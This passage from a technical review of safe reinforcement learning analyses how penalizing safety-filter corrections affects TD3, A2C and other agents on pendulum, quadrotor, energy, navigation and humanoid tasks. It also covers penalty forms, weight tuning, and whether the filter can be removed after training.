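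| Quadrotor, TD3 | −49.4 (194) | −49.8 (170) | −43.8 (64) | −43.3 (66) | −42.8 (46) |
| Energy, TD3 | −16.1 (17.2) | −18.7 (3.1) | −20.0 (0.4) | −23.1 (0) | −20.9 (0) |
| Navigation, TD3 | −34.2 (84) | −34.2 (86) | −32.7 (80) | −39.1 (94) | −48.1 (97) |
| Pendulum, A2C | −177.1 (170) | −32.9 (1.0) | −24.6 (0.5) | −114.2 (51) | −156.4 (39) |
| Quadrotor, A2C | −66.1 (200) | −50.5 (162) | −52.8 (98) | −50.3 (64) | −51.5 (80) |
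| Energy, A2C | −14.1 (17.5) | −14.1 (12.6) | −13.9 (7.3) | −13.7 (4.7) | −13.4 (2.2) |
| Navigation, A2C | −19.5 (57) | −22.0 (66) | −41.3 (97) | −50.2 (100) | −56.1 (100) |

The average counts never exceed 200 in the balancing tasks, 100 in navigation and 23 in energy management. Episodes probably last about that many steps.

### Where the penalty helps

Without a penalty, the filter corrected the TD3 quadrotor policy on nearly every step, 194 times per episode, even though the point where the quadrotor should hover is well inside the safe set. Action aliasing does the most damage in this situation. At w = 0.1, the penalty was too weak to change much. At w = 2, corrections fell to 46 per episode and the return rose from −49.4 to −42.8.

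The drop in interventions is far too large to be due to chance, but the gain in return is less certain. The standard error of the 6.6-point gain would be 1.6 points if all 70 evaluations were independent, but 5.1 points if all the variation came from differences between the seven training runs.

A2C gained even more on the pendulum. Without a penalty, its policies returned −177 and the filter intervened on most steps. Setting w = 0.5 raised the return to −24.6, but most of that gain disappeared at w = 2, where the return was −156.

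The averages for A2C on the pendulum also combine very different runs. At w = 0.1, the mean return is −32.9 with a standard deviation of 57.9, although no episode can return more than zero. Six runs near −9 and one near −175 would produce almost exactly these figures. The failed run would be about as bad as the unpenalized policies, but its policy would have learned to avoid corrections without learning to balance. The filter intervened only once per episode on average across all runs, so the failed run could have had at most about seven interventions per episode.

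Markgraf and colleagues plot the interquartile mean, which averages only the middle half of the results and so would exclude a single failed run out of seven. The plots also show only the best of the four weights for each method. Both choices make the penalty look safer than it does in the full tables.

### The pendulum under TD3: little left to correct

TD3 did not need a penalty on the pendulum. Without one, its policies triggered about one intervention per hundred episodes and had a return of −11.5. Adding the penalty lowered the return at every weight, down to −45.5 at w = 2. This 34-point drop is more than three times its standard error, even if all the variation came from differences between the seven runs.

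To picture this loss, take the reward at each step, which is

−(ϑ² + 0.1ϑ̇² + 0.001u²),

where ϑ is the angle from upright in radians, ϑ̇ is its rate of change and u is the action, between −8 and 8. Over 200 steps, a return of −45.5 is about what a pendulum would earn by standing still 27 degrees from upright, leaving aside the small cost of the action.

There were almost no corrections to avoid, so the penalized policy did not give up return in exchange for fewer of them. Suppose we score the unpenalized policy with the penalty at w = 2. Even if each of its rare corrections had the largest possible size, 16, the penalty would lower its score by fewer than 8 points per episode, to about −19. The policy trained with the penalty scores −45.5 by the same measure. The penalty must have interfered with learning, since the policy trained with it does worse on that objective than the policy trained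 without it.

Markgraf and colleagues note that larger weights can hurt badly here but don't say why. One plausible cause is the size of the penalties. At w = 2, a single correction of size 4 subtracts 32 points from the reward, almost three times what a good policy loses in a whole episode. Such corrections occur early in training, when the policy is still poor and the algorithm adds noise to explore. A critic that has to fit penalties this large may give poor estimates of the much smaller differences in task reward near the balance point. The algorithm's settings may have made this worse, because they were tuned on rewards without a penalty.

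### Energy management: no corrections and a lower return

In energy management under TD3, the penalty lowered the return at every weight, even though it removed more corrections there than in any other case. Corrections fell from 17.2 per episode to 3.1 at w = 0.1 and to zero at w = 1 and w = 2. The return fell from −16.1 without the penalty to −23.1 at w = 1. This 7-point loss has a standard error somewhere between 1.8 and 5.6, so its size is uncertain.

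The argument about filtering twice implies that a policy could have earned the same −16.1 without corrections by proposing the actions the filter had been executing. TD3 instead found policies that were safe in a different way and earned less reward.

They may have kept a margin to the limits. Exploration noise can push a stochastic policy inwards, as the Gaussian example showed, and TD3 is partly subject to the same effect although its policy is deterministic. Standard TD3 adds a little noise to the next action when it computes the critic's target, so it undervalues states in which the policy proposes an action right at the limit. The critic network may also smooth out the kink at the boundary and undervalue the safe actions just inside it. When the cheapest safe action is at the limit, any margin costs money. Markgraf and colleagues did not measure such a margin, so this explanation is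 untested.

A2C did better on the same task. At w = 2, its interventions fell from 17.5 to 2.2 while its return rose slightly, from −14.1 to −13.4. That rise is tiny compared with the standard deviation of about 8, but A2C showed no sign of the loss seen under TD3. So whether the penalty does harm depends on the algorithm as well as the task.

### Navigation: a penalty that increases corrections

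In the navigation task, a heavy penalty on corrections led to more corrections. Under A2C, they rose from 57 per episode without a penalty to 97 at w = 0.5 and 100 at w = 1 and w = 2, while the return fell from −19.5 without a penalty to −56.1 at w = 2. Corrections also increased under TD3, but only at w = 1 and above. Markgraf and colleagues write that performance under A2C deteriorates slightly in this task. That is true at the best weight, w = 0.1, but the drop at w = 2 is 36.6 points, about four times the largest plausible standard error.

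In the navigation task, the damage from the penalty has to come from learning over many states and steps, because the one-state example gives no reason to expect it. Markgraf and colleagues repeated their one-state experiment for this task. Without a penalty and with the filter in the environment, the proposal settled outside the safe set, at a point that the filter maps to the best safe action. The policy therefore lost nothing as long as the filter stayed on, and the penalty could improve little. With a penalty, the proposal moved towards that same best safe action.

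The spread of the intervention counts suggests that the penalty turned episodes with few corrections into episodes with constant ones, rather than adding a few corrections to each episode. Without a penalty, A2C had a mean of 57 interventions and a standard deviation of 44.8. If counts can only lie between 0 and 100, the largest possible standard deviation for that mean is 49.5, reached only when every episode has either 0 or 100 interventions. Most episodes must therefore have been close to one extreme or the other, with the filter either almost idle or active almost throughout. At w = 1 and w = 2, the standard deviation is zero, and the filter intervened exactly 100 times in every one of the 70 evaluations.

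### Noise, stalling or longer episodes?

Exploration noise may reduce the return somewhat in navigation, but it can't be the main reason for the extra corrections. In the Gaussian example, a larger weight moves the average proposal further into the safe set, so return falls but corrections become rarer. In navigation, return fell and corrections became more frequent. TD3 shows the same pattern with a deterministic policy, so noise in the policy isn't needed to produce it.

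Stalling fits the numbers better. Suppose the agent heads straight for the goal, meets the obstacle, and stops in front of it while still proposing to move forward. The filter then intervenes on every remaining step of the episode, and the agent receives a low reward each time.

A squared penalty can even favour stalling. A stalled agent that receives a hundred corrections of size 0.1 incurs a total penalty of w, while an agent still learning the way round the obstacle incurs 4w if it needs four corrections of size 1. The stalled agent is corrected 25 times as often but incurs a quarter of the penalty. While the policy is still unskilled, a large weight can make standing still score higher than practising the detour, much as the cart's penalized score was higher for a speed of 0.2 than for a proposal of 3.

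The stalled agent could avoid even the small penalty by proposing to stand still, so something must be keeping its proposals outside the safe set. The gradient of a squared penalty shrinks as the proposal nears the boundary, so a slight error in the learned gradient is enough to keep the proposal just outside. Another possible cause is that very few actions are safe right beside an obstacle, so the filter would correct almost anything the policy proposed.

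Episode length could explain part of the increase. If an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, an agent that never gets there has more steps on which it can be corrected and receive a negative reward. The average of 57 interventions without a penalty could then be low partly because successful episodes ended early. But longer episodes alone would not make the filter intervene on every step, as it apparently did at w = 1 and w = 2.

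The paper tests none of these three explanations. The results support Markgraf and colleagues' broader account that the conflict between goal and limits makes the penalty risky, but they don't identify the mechanism. The agent's paths, final distance from the goal, episode lengths and average correction size would show whether it stalls.

The size of the corrections matters for the other tasks as well. An intervention count treats a correction of 0.001 the same as one of 3, but the penalty depends on the squared size, so the count can rise while the penalty falls. It is also unclear how much the filter helps a policy that it corrects on every step, since the policy may be just outside the boundary or far beyond it.

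### The distance loss and the penalty critic on the same tasks

The results so far are for the penalty in the reward. Markgraf and colleagues also tested the two designs that differentiate through the filter. The distance loss penalizes only the current correction, while the penalty critic also predicts later ones. Under TD3, differentiating through the filter with neither addition gave clearly worse returns than treating the filter as part of the environment, except on the pendulum. Several runs failed to converge. Adding either one helped in all four tasks, at least at its best weight.

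| Task and design, TD3 | No penalty | w = 0.1 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 | w = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, distance loss | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.1 (1.3) | −8.8 (2.5) | −8.3 (1.4) | −8.5 (18.6) |
| Pendulum, penalty critic | −10.5 (4.1) | −8.7 (5.5) | −7.6 (8.9) | −9.6 (13.1) | −7.5 (16.5) |
| Quadrotor, distance loss | −66.3 (200) | −66.9 (199) | −59.1 (170) | −50.0 (182) | −49.3 (193) |
| Quadrotor, penalty critic | −66.3 (200) | −62.5 (193) | −53.5 (145) | −54.2 (142) | −44.3 (135) |
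| Energy, distance loss | −26.5 (23.0) | −21.6 (16.2) | −15.6 (13.9) | −13.6 (15.8) | −18.4 (8.6) |
| Energy, penalty critic | −26.5 (23.0) | −14.6 (14.1) | −12.7 (15.1) | −14.4 (11.1) | −12.6 (11.7) |
| Navigation, distance loss | −51.3 (82) | −26.3 (42) | −26.1 (44) | −28.2 (43) | −28.9 (40) |
| Navigation, penalty critic | −51.3 (82) | −31.7 (50) | −31.0 (43) | −36.1 (46) | −42.0 (39) |

On the quadrotor, the penalty critic had the better return at three of the four weights. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the distance loss stopping at the boundary, since the best actions for balancing lie inside it. The intervention counts are consistent with this explanation. With the distance loss and w = 2, the return improved by 17 points but the filter still intervened 193 times per episode, as one would expect if the proposals had come close to the boundary but stopped just outside it.

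The two designs performed almost equally well on the pendulum. Each was ahead at two of the four weights, and their best returns differed by 0.6 points, with standard deviations of about 6. In energy management, the penalty critic led at three weights, but the best results were again only a point apart.

In navigation, the distance loss outperformed the penalty critic at every weight, by 5 points at w = 0.1 and 13 at w = 2. The best safe actions here are on the boundary of the safe set, so the penalty critic's ability to move actions further into the set doesn't help, and Markgraf and colleagues call the distance loss more efficient in this case. The penalty critic may also make learning worse by predicting later corrections. Passing close to an obstacle risks such corrections, so the critic discourages it even when it is the shortest way to the goal.

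The comparison with the reward penalty supports the same conclusion. In navigation at w = 2, the two designs that count later corrections had returns of −48.1 (reward penalty) and −42.0 (penalty critic), against −28.9 for the distance loss. If pulling proposals towards the safe set were enough to lower returns this much, the distance loss should have done so too. The comparison with the reward penalty is confounded, however, because only that design leaves the filter in the environment.

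On the pendulum, by contrast, the penalty critic does as well as the distance loss, and only the reward penalty fails. Both successful designs train the task critic on task rewards alone. This fits the idea that large penalties distort the critic's estimate of the task when one network has to learn both task rewards and penalties. In energy management, too, the reward penalty lowered TD3's return while the penalty critic raised it, although the two started from different unpenalized baselines. But sharing a critic does not always hurt performance, since the reward penalty achieved the best quadrotor return, −42.8.

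In one case on the pendulum, more interventions also went with a better return. With the penalty critic, the filter intervened 5.5 times per episode at w = 0.1 and 16.5 times at w = 2, compared with 4.1 times without a penalty, yet the return improved from −10.5 to −7.5. The counts vary so much between evaluations that the trend may be due to chance.

Markgraf and colleagues compared the designs with Kruskal–Wallis and Dunn's tests, which rank the results instead of assuming a normal distribution. In every task, at least one of the two designs that differentiate through the filter matched or beat TD3 with the reward penalty. They compared each design at the best of four weights, so someone who has to pick a weight in advance may do worse.

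The weight w also affects how well the penalty critic learns, because the critic's targets grow in proportion to w. Markgraf and colleagues found that the critic's loss was stable and interventions fell during training at all four weights on the pendulum and energy management tasks. On the quadrotor task, this happened only at the higher weights, while the navigation task went best with a low weight.

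Under A2C, the penalty critic and the reward penalty are in effect the same method, so only the distance loss is different. Markgraf and colleagues conclude that the distance loss usually does worse than the penalty-based methods. Its best return was lower on the quadrotor (−58.6 against −50.3) and slightly lower in navigation (−24.8 against −22.0). But on the pendulum it returned between −7.1 and −8.0 at every weight, far better than the reward penalty's best average of −24.6. In navigation, its return also fell less at large weights, to −40.7 at w = 2, compared with −56.1 for the reward penalty.

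The appendix repeats the TD3 values in the distance-loss column for energy management under A2C, so that column has no usable result. The results for the reward penalty and the penalty critic differ in the same table, but both show fewer interventions with no loss of return, so the contrast with TD3 holds whichever is right.

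## Which form of penalty works best, and how is its weight set?

Published experiments have not shown which form of penalty works best. Most methods penalize the squared size of the correction, but a constant penalty improved training in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022). For any form, the weight must be retuned for each task because its effect depends on the units of the action and the reward, the exploration noise and the discount factor.

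### Four penalties for the same overshoot

Take the cart one metre from the wall again, where speeds up to 1 m/s are safe. For an unsafe proposal, the penalty can be

- a constant w,
- w times the size of the correction,
- w times the squared size of the correction, or
- w times the barrier violation b − a·u, the amount by which the proposal breaks the barrier condition.

The table gives the penalty for two unsafe proposals and the slope at each, which is how fast the penalty rises with the proposed speed.

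| Penalty | Cost at 1.2 | Slope at 1.2 | Cost at 3 | Slope at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | w | 0 | w | 0 |
| Distance | 0.2w | w | 2w | w |
| Squared distance | 0.04w | 0.4w | 4w | 4w |
| Barrier violation | 0.2w | w | 2w | w |

The constant penalty indicates only that the proposal was unsafe. It lowers the plateau beyond the boundary but leaves it flat, so an accurate critic still gives a deterministic policy at 3 no gradient to follow. A neural network critic smooths the jump at the boundary, which may help proposals that are already close to it.

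The distance penalty pushes equally hard everywhere outside the safe set, while the squared penalty pushes hard far away and hardly at all near the boundary. Suppose the proposal starts at 3, only the penalty acts on it, w is 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. The distance penalty moves the proposal by 0.1 per update, so it reaches the limit of 1 after 20 updates. The squared penalty moves it by 0.4 in the first update, but after 20 updates it is still at 1.02. A policy trained with the squared penalty may keep needing tiny corrections, each of which counts as an intervention.

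Squaring also penalizes large corrections very heavily. In the pendulum task of Markgraf and colleagues, a correction can be as large as 16. With w = 2, the squared penalty for that correction would be 512 points, compared with 32 for the distance penalty and 2 for the constant one. Their unpenalized TD3 policy lost only about 11.5 points in a whole episode. If such large penalties spoiled the critic's estimates in that task, the distance penalty would be an obvious remedy, but Markgraf and colleagues squared the correction at every weight and so did not test it.

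On the cart, the barrier violation equals the correction distance only because ‖a‖ is 1. If ‖a‖ were 0.1, the correction for a violation of 0.1 would be ten times as large, so the squared penalty would rise from 0.01w to w, while the violation penalty would stay at 0.1w. The violation penalty has slope w‖a‖, so it would also push the proposal back only a tenth as hard.

Markgraf and colleagues call a loss based on constraint violation theoretically similar to one based on squared distance. Both push proposals towards the safe set, but with different strengths. The violation also depends on how the designer scales h. With a linear α, h and 10h give the same filter and corrections, but the violation is ten times as large for 10h. A predictive filter has no barrier condition to violate, and Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues point out that penalties designed for one kind of filter can't be used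 with others.

### Noise gives the constant penalty a slope

The constant penalty works better if the policy is random, because its average then depends on how often proposals exceed the limit, and that frequency changes smoothly with the mean of the distribution. The next table shows how fast the average penalty rises with the mean when the cart's proposals follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.5.

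| Penalty | Mean 0.5 | Mean 1.2 | Mean 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.48w | 0.74w | 0.0003w |
| Distance | 0.16w | 0.66w | 1.00w |
| Squared distance | 0.08w | 0.63w | 4.00w |

With the mean just outside the limit, all three penalties push about equally hard. At a mean of 3, the constant penalty barely pushes, because nearly every proposal is unsafe and a small change in the mean doesn't alter that. At a mean of 0.5, it pushes about six times as hard as the squared penalty. A constant penalty makes a noisy policy keep a wider margin from the limit because it penalizes a slight overshoot as much as a large one.

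### What the experiments compared

Krasowski and colleagues define an adaption penalty as any amount subtracted from the reward after the agent proposes an unsafe action. Their definition allows a term proportional to the distance between the proposed and corrected actions. However, their experiments compared a constant penalty with no penalty, so they didn't test whether the size of the correction adds useful information.

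The experiments trained policies to balance a pendulum and to hover a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used TD3, SAC, DQN (which chooses from a finite list of actions) and two versions of PPO, one with continuous and one with discrete actions. Each combination was run with ten random seeds. One filter projected unsafe proposals onto the safe set, while the other two replaced them with either a random safe action or the action of a fail-safe controller.

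Averaged over all five algorithms, the constant penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions during quadrotor training, with both projection and replacement. The finished policies' results are more mixed. The table shows their mean quadrotor reward over 30 episodes, with the share of steps that the filter corrected in brackets. The reward is apparently per step and shifted so that a perfect step earns zero. The table leaves out DQN, whose filtered policies all scored close to zero.

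| Algorithm | Projection, no penalty | Projection, constant penalty | Fail-safe action, no penalty | Fail-safe action, constant penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, continuous | −0.31 (47%) | −0.33 (44%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (8%) |
| PPO, discrete | −0.34 (46%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.19 (1%) |
| TD3 | −0.25 (26%) | −0.22 (26%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.20 (5%) |
| SAC | −0.20 (52%) | −0.19 (49%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.17 (4%) |

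Across all twelve comparisons, including those with random replacements, the penalty raised the reward in eight, lowered it in three and left it unchanged in one. Many of the differences are small compared with the spread between episodes, which reached 0.16 for PPO.

With projection, the penalty nearly eliminated corrections for discrete PPO but hardly changed them for the other three algorithms. This is roughly what we would expect from the slopes. Discrete PPO chooses from a short list of actions, so it can try safe and unsafe ones and compare the results without needing a slope. TD3 follows the slope of its critic, and a constant penalty has no slope away from the boundary. Continuous PPO and SAC explore at random, but this helps little if their mean action is far outside the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues did not measure how far outside it was.

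Most policies learned to balance the pendulum without any corrections, whether or not they were penalized. Under TD3 and SAC, the penalty lowered the reward by 0.01 to 0.02 with all three filters. These differences are too small to mean much individually, but they are consistent with Markgraf and colleagues' finding that a penalty helps little when the filter rarely intervenes.

A constant penalty makes more sense for filters that replace actions, because the size of the correction is then a poor measure of how unsafe the proposal was. If the filter substitutes a random safe action, the distance between proposal and replacement depends partly on chance. If the filter always brakes the cart to a stop, a proposal of 1.01 receives a correction of 1.01, although that proposal was barely unsafe.

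The evidence for penalizing corrections by their size is less detailed. In a 2023 study of demand response, in which electricity users adjust their consumption to prices, Markgraf and Althoff compared a penalty proportional to the correction with a constant penalty and no penalty. According to Markgraf and colleagues, agents with the proportional penalty often outperformed the others, but they give no figures for the difference. They also say that Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues confirmed the finding on a real quadrotor. However, those flights compared different weights of the squared penalty with unfiltered training and did not test a constant correction penalty.

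Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues report that the squared penalty worked best of the forms they tried, though they give no figures. This supports using it as a default, but it doesn't show how much worse the alternatives were, or whether each was tested with a well-chosen weight.

Researchers also use the word "proportional" loosely. Markgraf and colleagues apply it to their squared penalty. Krasowski and colleagues' survey cites Xiao Wang's 2022 work on motion planning with barrier functions for a penalty proportional to distance, while Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues cite the same work for a squared penalty. A reported advantage of "proportional" penalties may therefore apply to either the linear or the squared form.

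Two other comparisons from that period address different questions. Wang compared projection with a method that lets the policy choose only from safe actions. That method reached the goal less often, perhaps because it had just three actions to choose from. A 2023 benchmark by Kasaura and colleagues covers robot control with deterministic policies and fixed action limits. Markgraf and colleagues say it compares basic and improved ways to build in the projection, so it is mainly relevant to where the penalty enters.

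For a projection filter with continuous actions, the squared penalty is a reasonable first choice because it works with any such filter and provides a direction for improvement even when the proposed action is far outside the safe set. The unsquared distance is worth trying if corrections are huge early in training or if many tiny ones remain at the end.

### Why a weight does not carry over to another task

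The noisy cart from the earlier calculation shows three of the reasons at once. With a reward of k per unit of speed and noise of standard deviation σ, the best mean proposal lies exactly on the limit when

w = 0.627k/σ.

For k = 1 and σ = 0.2, this weight is 3.1. Multiplying the task reward by ten raises it to 31, while reducing the noise to 0.05 instead raises it to 12.5. A weight that gave one policy a comfortable margin can therefore leave another relying on the filter, even on the same cart.

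The third reason is the unit of the action. Suppose the policy outputs decimetres per second instead of metres per second. The proposal of 1.2 becomes 12, the limit becomes 10, and the correction grows from 0.2 to 2. The squared penalty grows from 0.04w to 4w, so w has to be 100 times smaller to have the same effect. The formula gives the same factor, because k falls by a factor of ten and σ rises by a factor of ten. The distance penalty grows by a factor of ten, while the constant penalty and the barrier violation don't change, provided that h stays in metres.

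Such conversions are easy to overlook. The real drone used by Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues takes roll and pitch commands in radians. One radian is 57.3 degrees, so their weight of 10 would correspond to about 0.003 if the angles were in degrees. Many programs also have the policy work with actions rescaled to the range from −1 to 1. For a pendulum with actions between −8 and 8, a weight of 2 on the original actions equals a weight of 128 on the rescaled ones.

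When an action has several components, the units also affect how heavily a correction to each one is penalized. In Krasowski and colleagues' quadrotor task, the thrust command has a range of 3 and the angle command a range of about 0.52. A squared penalty on the raw values would penalize a correction of a tenth of the range 33 times as much in thrust as in angle. Dividing each component by its range before squaring removes this imbalance. The weight is then the amount of reward subtracted for a correction across the full range of one component.

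The discount factor matters when the corrections come before the benefit. Suppose an agent learning to go around an obstacle receives a one-time penalty c for its corrections and then gains g more reward at every step. If the task never ends, the later reward is worth about g/(1 − γ), which is 50g for γ = 0.98 and 1,000g for γ = 0.999. The same penalty is therefore a much stronger deterrent at the lower discount factor. Krasowski and colleagues used 0.98 for TD3 and SAC and 0.999 for PPO on the same quadrotor, so the weight of a given penalty relative to later rewards can differ even within one benchmark.

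Markgraf and colleagues added the penalty to the reward and tried four weights on eight combinations of task and algorithm. Each weight gave the best return in at least one combination.

### Sweeps

The simplest way to set the weight is to train with several values and compare the results. Because an initial guess can be far too high or too low, the first sweep should increase the weight tenfold at each step, as Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues did from 0.1 to 100. A second sweep can then test more closely spaced values around the best one.

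The sweep should score each policy with and without the filter, using a simulator for the unfiltered tests. One workable rule is to set a maximum acceptable loss in filtered return, then pick the weight with the best unfiltered results among those within that limit. In the drone simulations of Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues, a 2% tolerance would rule out w = 100 and lead to w = 10. Scoring only with the filter on would lead to w = 1, whose policies lost most of their return when the filter was removed.

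The unfiltered score should include the number of violations and the worst episodes as well as the average return, since they show what would happen if the filter failed. It also helps to record both the number of corrections and their average size. The chosen weight needs to be checked with a fresh set of training runs, since the best of several noisy results tends to look better than it is.

### Schedules

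Krasowski et al., Markgraf et al. and Pizarro Bejarano et al. all kept the penalty fixed within each training run, so their results can't show whether changing the weight during training would help. The mechanisms described so far suggest when it might.

A weight that starts low and rises lets the policy learn the task first, while the filter keeps the system safe. Starting low could avoid the very large penalties that an untrained policy would otherwise receive. A rising weight also suits algorithms whose exploration noise shrinks over time. On the cart, keeping the best mean exactly on the limit while σ falls from 0.2 to 0.05 requires w to rise from 3.1 to 12.5. However, the policy may spend its early training on the plateau and have to unlearn bad proposals later. A falling weight moves the policy off the plateau early and then lets it use more of the safe set.

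Off-policy algorithms reuse old records, so if the records contain the penalized reward, changing the weight mixes penalties computed with different weights. The algorithm should instead store the task reward and the squared correction separately, and combine them with the current weight when it draws a batch. A critic trained on the combined reward still has to adapt after every weight change. A separate penalty critic avoids this if it learns the sum of squared corrections without the weight, and the algorithm multiplies the critic's slope by w only in the policy update.

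### A multiplier that adjusts itself

The designer can also choose a target for the corrections and let the algorithm find the weight. The problem is then to maximize the task return while keeping the average squared correction below a target ε. Training alternates between two steps:

1. The algorithm trains the policy for a while with the current w and measures the average squared correction, C.
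2. It replaces w with max(0, w + η(C − ε)), where η is a small step size.

The weight rises while corrections exceed the target and falls when they are below it. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues mention this kind of scheme, a Lagrangian method, as an established way to train policies under safety constraints, but object that such methods may have to break the constraints to learn. That objection doesn't apply if the constraint limits corrections and the filter stays on, because the filter keeps the system safe while corrections still exceed the target.

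The target is easier to choose than the weight. For the noisy cart with σ = 0.2 and k = 1, a target of 0.01 means a typical correction of 0.1 m/s, and the weight settles at about 7.2. If the designer multiplies the reward by ten, the weight settles at about 72 and the policy behaves as before. Changing the action's unit still requires a new target, but the conversion is simple.

The method has a weakness when the policy can copy the filter exactly. Avoiding corrections then doesn't reduce task return, so the constraint's ideal multiplier is zero. Once corrections fall below the target, the weight w shrinks towards zero and the plateau returns. The proposals may drift outwards again until w recovers, and the cycle repeats. Setting a small minimum for w prevents this.

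The update also assumes that a larger weight reduces corrections, but in the navigation task of Markgraf and colleagues, a larger weight often increased them. In that task, the extra corrections would cause the update to raise w, and the larger w would cause still more corrections. An upper limit on w would stop its growth but wouldn't repair the policy. Corrections that keep rising along with the weight are therefore a reason to stop the run and return to a smaller weight.

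## Can the filter be removed after training?

A policy trained with a correction penalty can often do its task without the filter, but the penalty cannot guarantee that it will do so safely. Three claims are easy to confuse here:

- The filter rarely has to correct the policy.
- The policy performs well alone, meaning with the filter off.
- The policy never breaks a limit alone.

The penalty trains the policy to need few corrections, and such a policy usually performs well without the filter. Guaranteeing its safety is harder, because a guarantee has to cover every state the system could reach, while training only shapes behaviour in the states it visits.

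### What rare corrections imply

Two runs of a test episode with the same starting state and random disturbances, one with the filter and one without, are identical until the filter makes its first correction. If it makes none, the policy would have acted the same without the filter.

Suppose that a fraction p of filtered episodes contain at least one correction, and that the filtered system never breaks a limit. Without the filter, the policy then breaks a limit in at most a fraction p of episodes. Removing the filter lowers the average return by at most p times the largest possible difference in return between two episodes.

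This makes the share of episodes with a correction more useful than the average number of corrections, which most papers report. An average of one per episode could mean a hundred corrections in one episode out of a hundred, so that p is 1%, or one correction in every episode, so that p is 100% and the argument provides no guarantee.

Testing can only estimate p, the probability that a filtered episode contains a correction. If 1,000 filtered episodes contain no correction, p is below about 0.3% with 95% confidence, but only for the mix of starting states and disturbances used in the test. Kim (2026), in *Is Your Safe Controller Actually Safe?*, points out that without a proof, even a system that has succeeded in a million trials can fail on the next one.

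The penalty limits the total squared size of the corrections, which is not the same as p. Under the ideal conditions described earlier, the best penalized return equals the best task return. If training ends within ε of that maximum, the policy's penalties wC can't exceed ε, so

C ≤ ε/w.

This helps explain why the weight matters in practice, even though every positive weight selects the same optimal policies. Training always stops somewhat short of the optimum, and for a given shortfall, a larger weight leaves less room for corrections. (The shortfall may itself grow with the weight, as the failures in navigation suggest.)

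But C can be small even if corrections are frequent, and the small errors that the filter was correcting can add up once it is off. Suppose the cart has reached a line it must not cross, and the policy keeps proposing to move forward at 0.01 m/s. Over twenty half-second steps, the total penalty with the filter on is only 0.002w, but without the filter the cart would end up 10 cm over the line.

Another problem is that the filter keeps training inside the safe set, so the policy gets no practice at recovering from a violation. With the filter off, a single bad action can take the system into a state that never occurred in training, where the network's output is unreliable and another bad action is more likely. This may be why the returns of the drone policies trained at w = 10 varied much more without the filter.

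### A guarantee for a policy that runs alone

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) presents SAILR, a training method designed for a policy that will eventually run without the filter. Wagener, Boots and Cheng were thinking of filters that need resources available only during training, such as heavy online planning.

SAILR does not look for the nearest safe action. It relies on a backup policy and an estimate of the probability of failure:

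1. The policy proposes an action, and the algorithm estimates how much likelier a failure becomes if the system executes it instead of following the backup policy.
2. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the backup policy takes over and steers the system to safety.
3. In the policy's training data, the episode ends at that point with a reward of −1.

The penalty is the same for every intervention, however far the proposed action was from a safe one. Since task rewards lie between 0 and 1, the policy also loses any reward it could have received in the rest of the episode.

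The guarantee assumes that failure is permanent and earns no further reward, and that the backup policy is safe with high probability from the starting states. It also assumes that the intervention rule meets a technical condition and that the learning algorithm comes within ε of the best score on the penalized problem. Write V for a policy's return and V_fail for its discounted probability of failure, both without the filter. The trained policy π then satisfies

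V_fail(π) ≤ V_fail(backup) + ε,

V(π*) − V(π) ≤ 2P/(1 − γ) + ε,

where π* is any policy used for comparison and P is the probability that π* would have triggered an intervention.

The safety bound follows from the same comparison of two runs as before. Each intervention gives the policy −1, whereas following the backup policy from that moment would have given it at least zero. If the discounted probability of an intervention exceeded ε, the policy could gain more than ε by imitating the backup policy at those moments, which contradicts the assumption about training. That probability is therefore at most ε, so removing the filter adds at most ε to the discounted probability of failure. A squared correction penalty doesn't give this bound, because it barely penalizes tiny corrections.

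The bound's weak point is ε, which nobody knows for a neural network policy. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible return is 100. A policy that scores 1 below the best, or 1% of that maximum, has ε = 1, and the bound then doesn't rule out certain failure. For the bound to keep the added probability of failure below 1%, the policy has to score within 0.01 of the best, which is a ten-thousandth of the highest possible return.

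Discounting weakens the guarantee further. With the same γ, a policy that always fails at step 500 has a discounted failure probability of only 0.7%. The return bound is also loose. If the comparison policy has a 10% probability of triggering an intervention, the bound allows a loss of 20 points out of 100.

Wagener and colleagues trained policies with PPO in simulated robotics tasks and report far fewer constraint violations during training than with standard safe-learning methods. They also report that the final policies performed well and ran safely without interventions. These results are evidence that a policy can perform well without the filter, but the formal guarantee still depends on an ε that the experiments can't measure.

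### CBF-RL: a humanoid robot without a runtime filter

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious case for removing the filter. They trained a humanoid robot with a barrier filter in simulation and then ran it on hardware without one. Humanoids have little spare computing power, and noisy sensors give a runtime filter an inaccurate estimate of the robot's state. A policy trained on noisy observations may handle the noise better than an explicit filter.

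During training, the system executes the filtered action. The reward also includes w times the term

min(a·u − b, 0) + exp(−‖u − F(x,u)‖²/σ²) − 1.

The first part is the negative of the barrier violation, which is zero for safe proposals. The second part is a correction penalty that starts at zero, falls roughly with the squared size of the correction, and levels off at −1. The constant σ sets how quickly it levels off. Yang and colleagues chose this form to avoid the instability of unbounded penalties, although the barrier violation in the same reward is unbounded.

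In the CBF-RL navigation task, h is the distance to the nearest obstacle or wall, so the vector a has length 1 and the violation equals the size of the correction. The whole term depends only on that size, so in this task it is effectively a correction penalty. With w = 100 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is about 35 points for a correction of 0.2 and 300 for a correction of 2, while the agent can earn at most 20 points per step for moving towards the goal. A squared penalty with the same weight would be 4 and 400 points. CBF-RL therefore penalizes small corrections much more heavily, which helps if the filter will be removed.

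For the humanoid, the term differs more from an ordinary correction penalty. The policy outputs target positions for twelve leg joints, but in the obstacle task the reward compares the velocity of the robot's body with the nearest safe velocity. The term therefore penalizes a movement that the policy controls only indirectly.

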